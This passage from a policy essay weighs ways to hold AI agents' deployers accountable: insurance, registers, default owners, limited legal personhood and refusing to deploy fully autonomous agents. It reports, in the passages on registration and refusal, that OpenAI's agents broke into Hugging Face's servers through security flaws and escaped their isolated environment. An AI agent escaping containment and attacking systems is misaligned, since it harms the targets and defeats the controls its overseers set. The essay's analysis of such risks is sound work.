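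To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often an agent fails, how much a failure costs and how many customers could suffer the same failure at once. The first of these is hard to measure when failures are rare. If an agent makes *n* test orders without a serious error, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

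After 300 faultless orders, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If a failed order costs £20,000, the expected loss could be up to £200 an order. The earlier estimate of £2 an order assumed a rate of one in 10,000. To show that the rate is that low, the insurer would need about 30,000 faultless orders, and a new version of the model could make those results out of date. A spending cap helps more than extra tests because it limits the loss even when nobody knows the failure rate.

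Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use optional standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including cover for directors. A deployer whose policy contains such a clause might learn only after a claim that its agents are not covered.

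Specialist insurance is also available. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The policies can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. They might not have covered the stock agent, which was working as usual but with a wrong figure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

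Its founders argue that insurers will make agents safer by demanding audits and limits, as they did with fire safety in buildings. The argument is sensible, though they have a product to sell. In 2022, however, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz found that insurers often do little to reduce the risks they cover, partly because they can raise the price or exclude the risk instead. The exclusions of 2026 fit this criticism fairly well. If a government made insurance compulsory while insurers were still withdrawing, it would in effect let them decide which agents could run. That might be acceptable for agents that control heating or move large sums, but excessive for agents that draft reports.

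### Registering agents, and a default owner

An outsider can claim against an agent's deployer only after finding out who the deployer is. A company's internal list of agents doesn't help, because outsiders can't see it. A public register of agents could work like the vehicle register, which links each number plate to a keeper who has to respond.

The nearest plan comes from Singapore. MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for finance, as Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports. It would give a bank information about:

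- who the agent is and whom it represents
- what authority and mandate it has
- where it comes from and how reliable it is

The bank would use this to decide what the agent may do and give it a secure channel. The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, also asked who bears responsibility if an agent goes beyond its instructions. The protocol would help a bank find the customer behind the agent, but someone would still have to decide whether the bank or the customer pays.

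In 2024, a group led by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan proposed identifiers for agents so that outsiders could trace harm and report problems. It also warned that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that run them. Registration also has little effect when an agent or its operator avoids identification. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers by exploiting security flaws, so a register would not have made them identify themselves. Registration would help most where a bank, cloud provider or online shop can refuse unregistered agents.

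Agents without an owner need a further rule. UK parking law has a useful model: if the keeper of a car doesn't say who was driving, the parking company can often claim the charge from the keeper. For an agent, the law could hold the following parties responsible, in this order:

1. the last registered owner's employer, until it transfers the agent or shuts it down
2. whoever pays for the agent's computing
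3. the hosting company, but only if it keeps the agent running after someone has reported it

Under this rule, employees who resign would not remain responsible for agents at their former workplace. The employer would have a strong reason to reassign agents promptly, because it could no longer use a gap in the register as an excuse. The hosting company's duty has to begin when it receives a report, since no cloud provider can inspect everything its customers run.

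### Legal personhood

An agent could have no employer, no living owner and nobody paying its bills, which would leave a court with nobody to hold responsible if it caused harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later.

One proposal is to give some agents a limited form of legal personhood. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, so an agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. Its main precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to defend against the claim, the court can sell the ship and use the money to pay the claim. Similarly, a court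 could seize an agent's funds or order an "arrest" of its software. The agent would need a stable address for this, either through registration with a trusted authority or through a cryptographic identity.

The comparison with ships shows that a court can act against a thing without believing it has a mind. It is weaker in other ways, because a ship is worth a lot of money and can be in only one harbour. An agent may have £200 in its account, which wouldn't pay to repair a flat, and copies of it may be running on other servers, so arresting one copy wouldn't stop the rest.

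The main objection to making agents legal persons is that people would use them to shield themselves from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised it in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering a status of "electronic person". If the distributor could register its heating agent as a legal person with £1,000 in assets, the neighbour might recover only that amount. Companies already use subsidiaries in this way, but a subsidiary at least has human directors with legal duties.

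Leibo and colleagues partly answer this, because they want to tailor the bundle to the case and focus mainly on agents whose owner doesn't exist or can't be found. A law could keep that focus by allowing claims against the agent only in addition to claims against people, so that anyone who launched the agent or profited from it would remain liable. This condition would keep the law from rewarding people for making their agents ownerless. Personhood would then be a way to get at the money of abandoned agents, and would be irrelevant to almost every agent that a business runs today.

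### Refusing to deploy some agents

Another possibility is not to run agents that nobody can answer for. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people rise as users give up more control. They compared statements about agents from companies and researchers against a list of values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. Their argument is about how harm can arise, and they didn't measure how often it does.

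They rank systems by how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which path the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what input |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code |

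The paper argues against developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because such systems might override human control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Its levels of autonomy don't depend on whether a person is present. The stock agent takes multiple steps but can use only the functions its developers gave it, so the paper's argument would not rule it out, even when it runs at 02:10 while everyone is asleep.

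All four researchers worked at Hugging Face when they wrote the paper, and about a year and a half later OpenAI's agents attacked the company. The attack supports their concern about agents that run their own code. It also shows a problem with any ban based on design, because the agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI had meant to keep them.

The usual objection to a ban is that it would sacrifice useful automation. Programmers rely on agents that write and run code, and the paper itself accepts that more autonomy can save time and help people with disabilities. Chia argues for a middle position in which agents have enough autonomy to be useful, within clearly defined boundaries. This is more practical for businesses than a ban, as long as agents stay within those boundaries. A deployer can also keep an agent but refuse it a single permission, such as the power to give up return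 rights.

### Which arrangements fit together

Each arrangement handles some parts of answering for an agent much better than others:

| Arrangement | Explain | Stop | Repair or pay | Bear a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | Can demand records from every team | Can pay for night staff and order a halt | The firm pays | A personal fine or ban, though rarely |
| Strict liability | Gives little reason to explain | Makes it costly not to | The deployer or provider, if solvent | The company loses money, careless or not |
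| Compulsory insurance | The insurer can ask for logs | The insurer can demand limits | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | Higher premiums |
| Registration and a default owner | Shows outsiders whom to ask | Shows whom to alert | Identifies who should pay | Identifies who should answer |
| Legal personhood | Nobody | A court, if it can find every copy | Only the agent's own funds | No person |
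| Refusal | No harm to explain | The agent never starts | No harm to repair | A penalty for running it anyway, if there is a ban |

Strict liability, insurance and registration work better together, as they do for cars. Victims can use the register to find the deployer, do not have to prove fault because liability is strict, and can be compensated from the insurance. Insurance alone helps less, because a liability policy pays only when the deployer is liable.

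Senior manager rules can be combined with all of these because they concern a person's conduct. The company would compensate the neighbour even if everyone had been careful, while the regulator would penalise a manager only for failing to take reasonable steps. A fine would have less effect if an insurer paid it, so the FCA's rules prohibit firms from insuring anyone against its fines.

Legal personhood for agents conflicts with strict liability if a claim against the agent replaces the claim against its deployer. A country that adopted the default-owner rule would also have little need for personhood, except for agents that no employer, customer or hosting company kept running.

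Insurance can also make it harder for deployers to explain what went wrong. Many liability policies forbid the customer from admitting fault without the insurer's consent. The operations manager might want to tell the installation firm that nobody had set a maximum order, but find that the policy forbids it. A law that made insurance compulsory for agents could solve this by letting deployers give a factual account of an incident without losing their cover.
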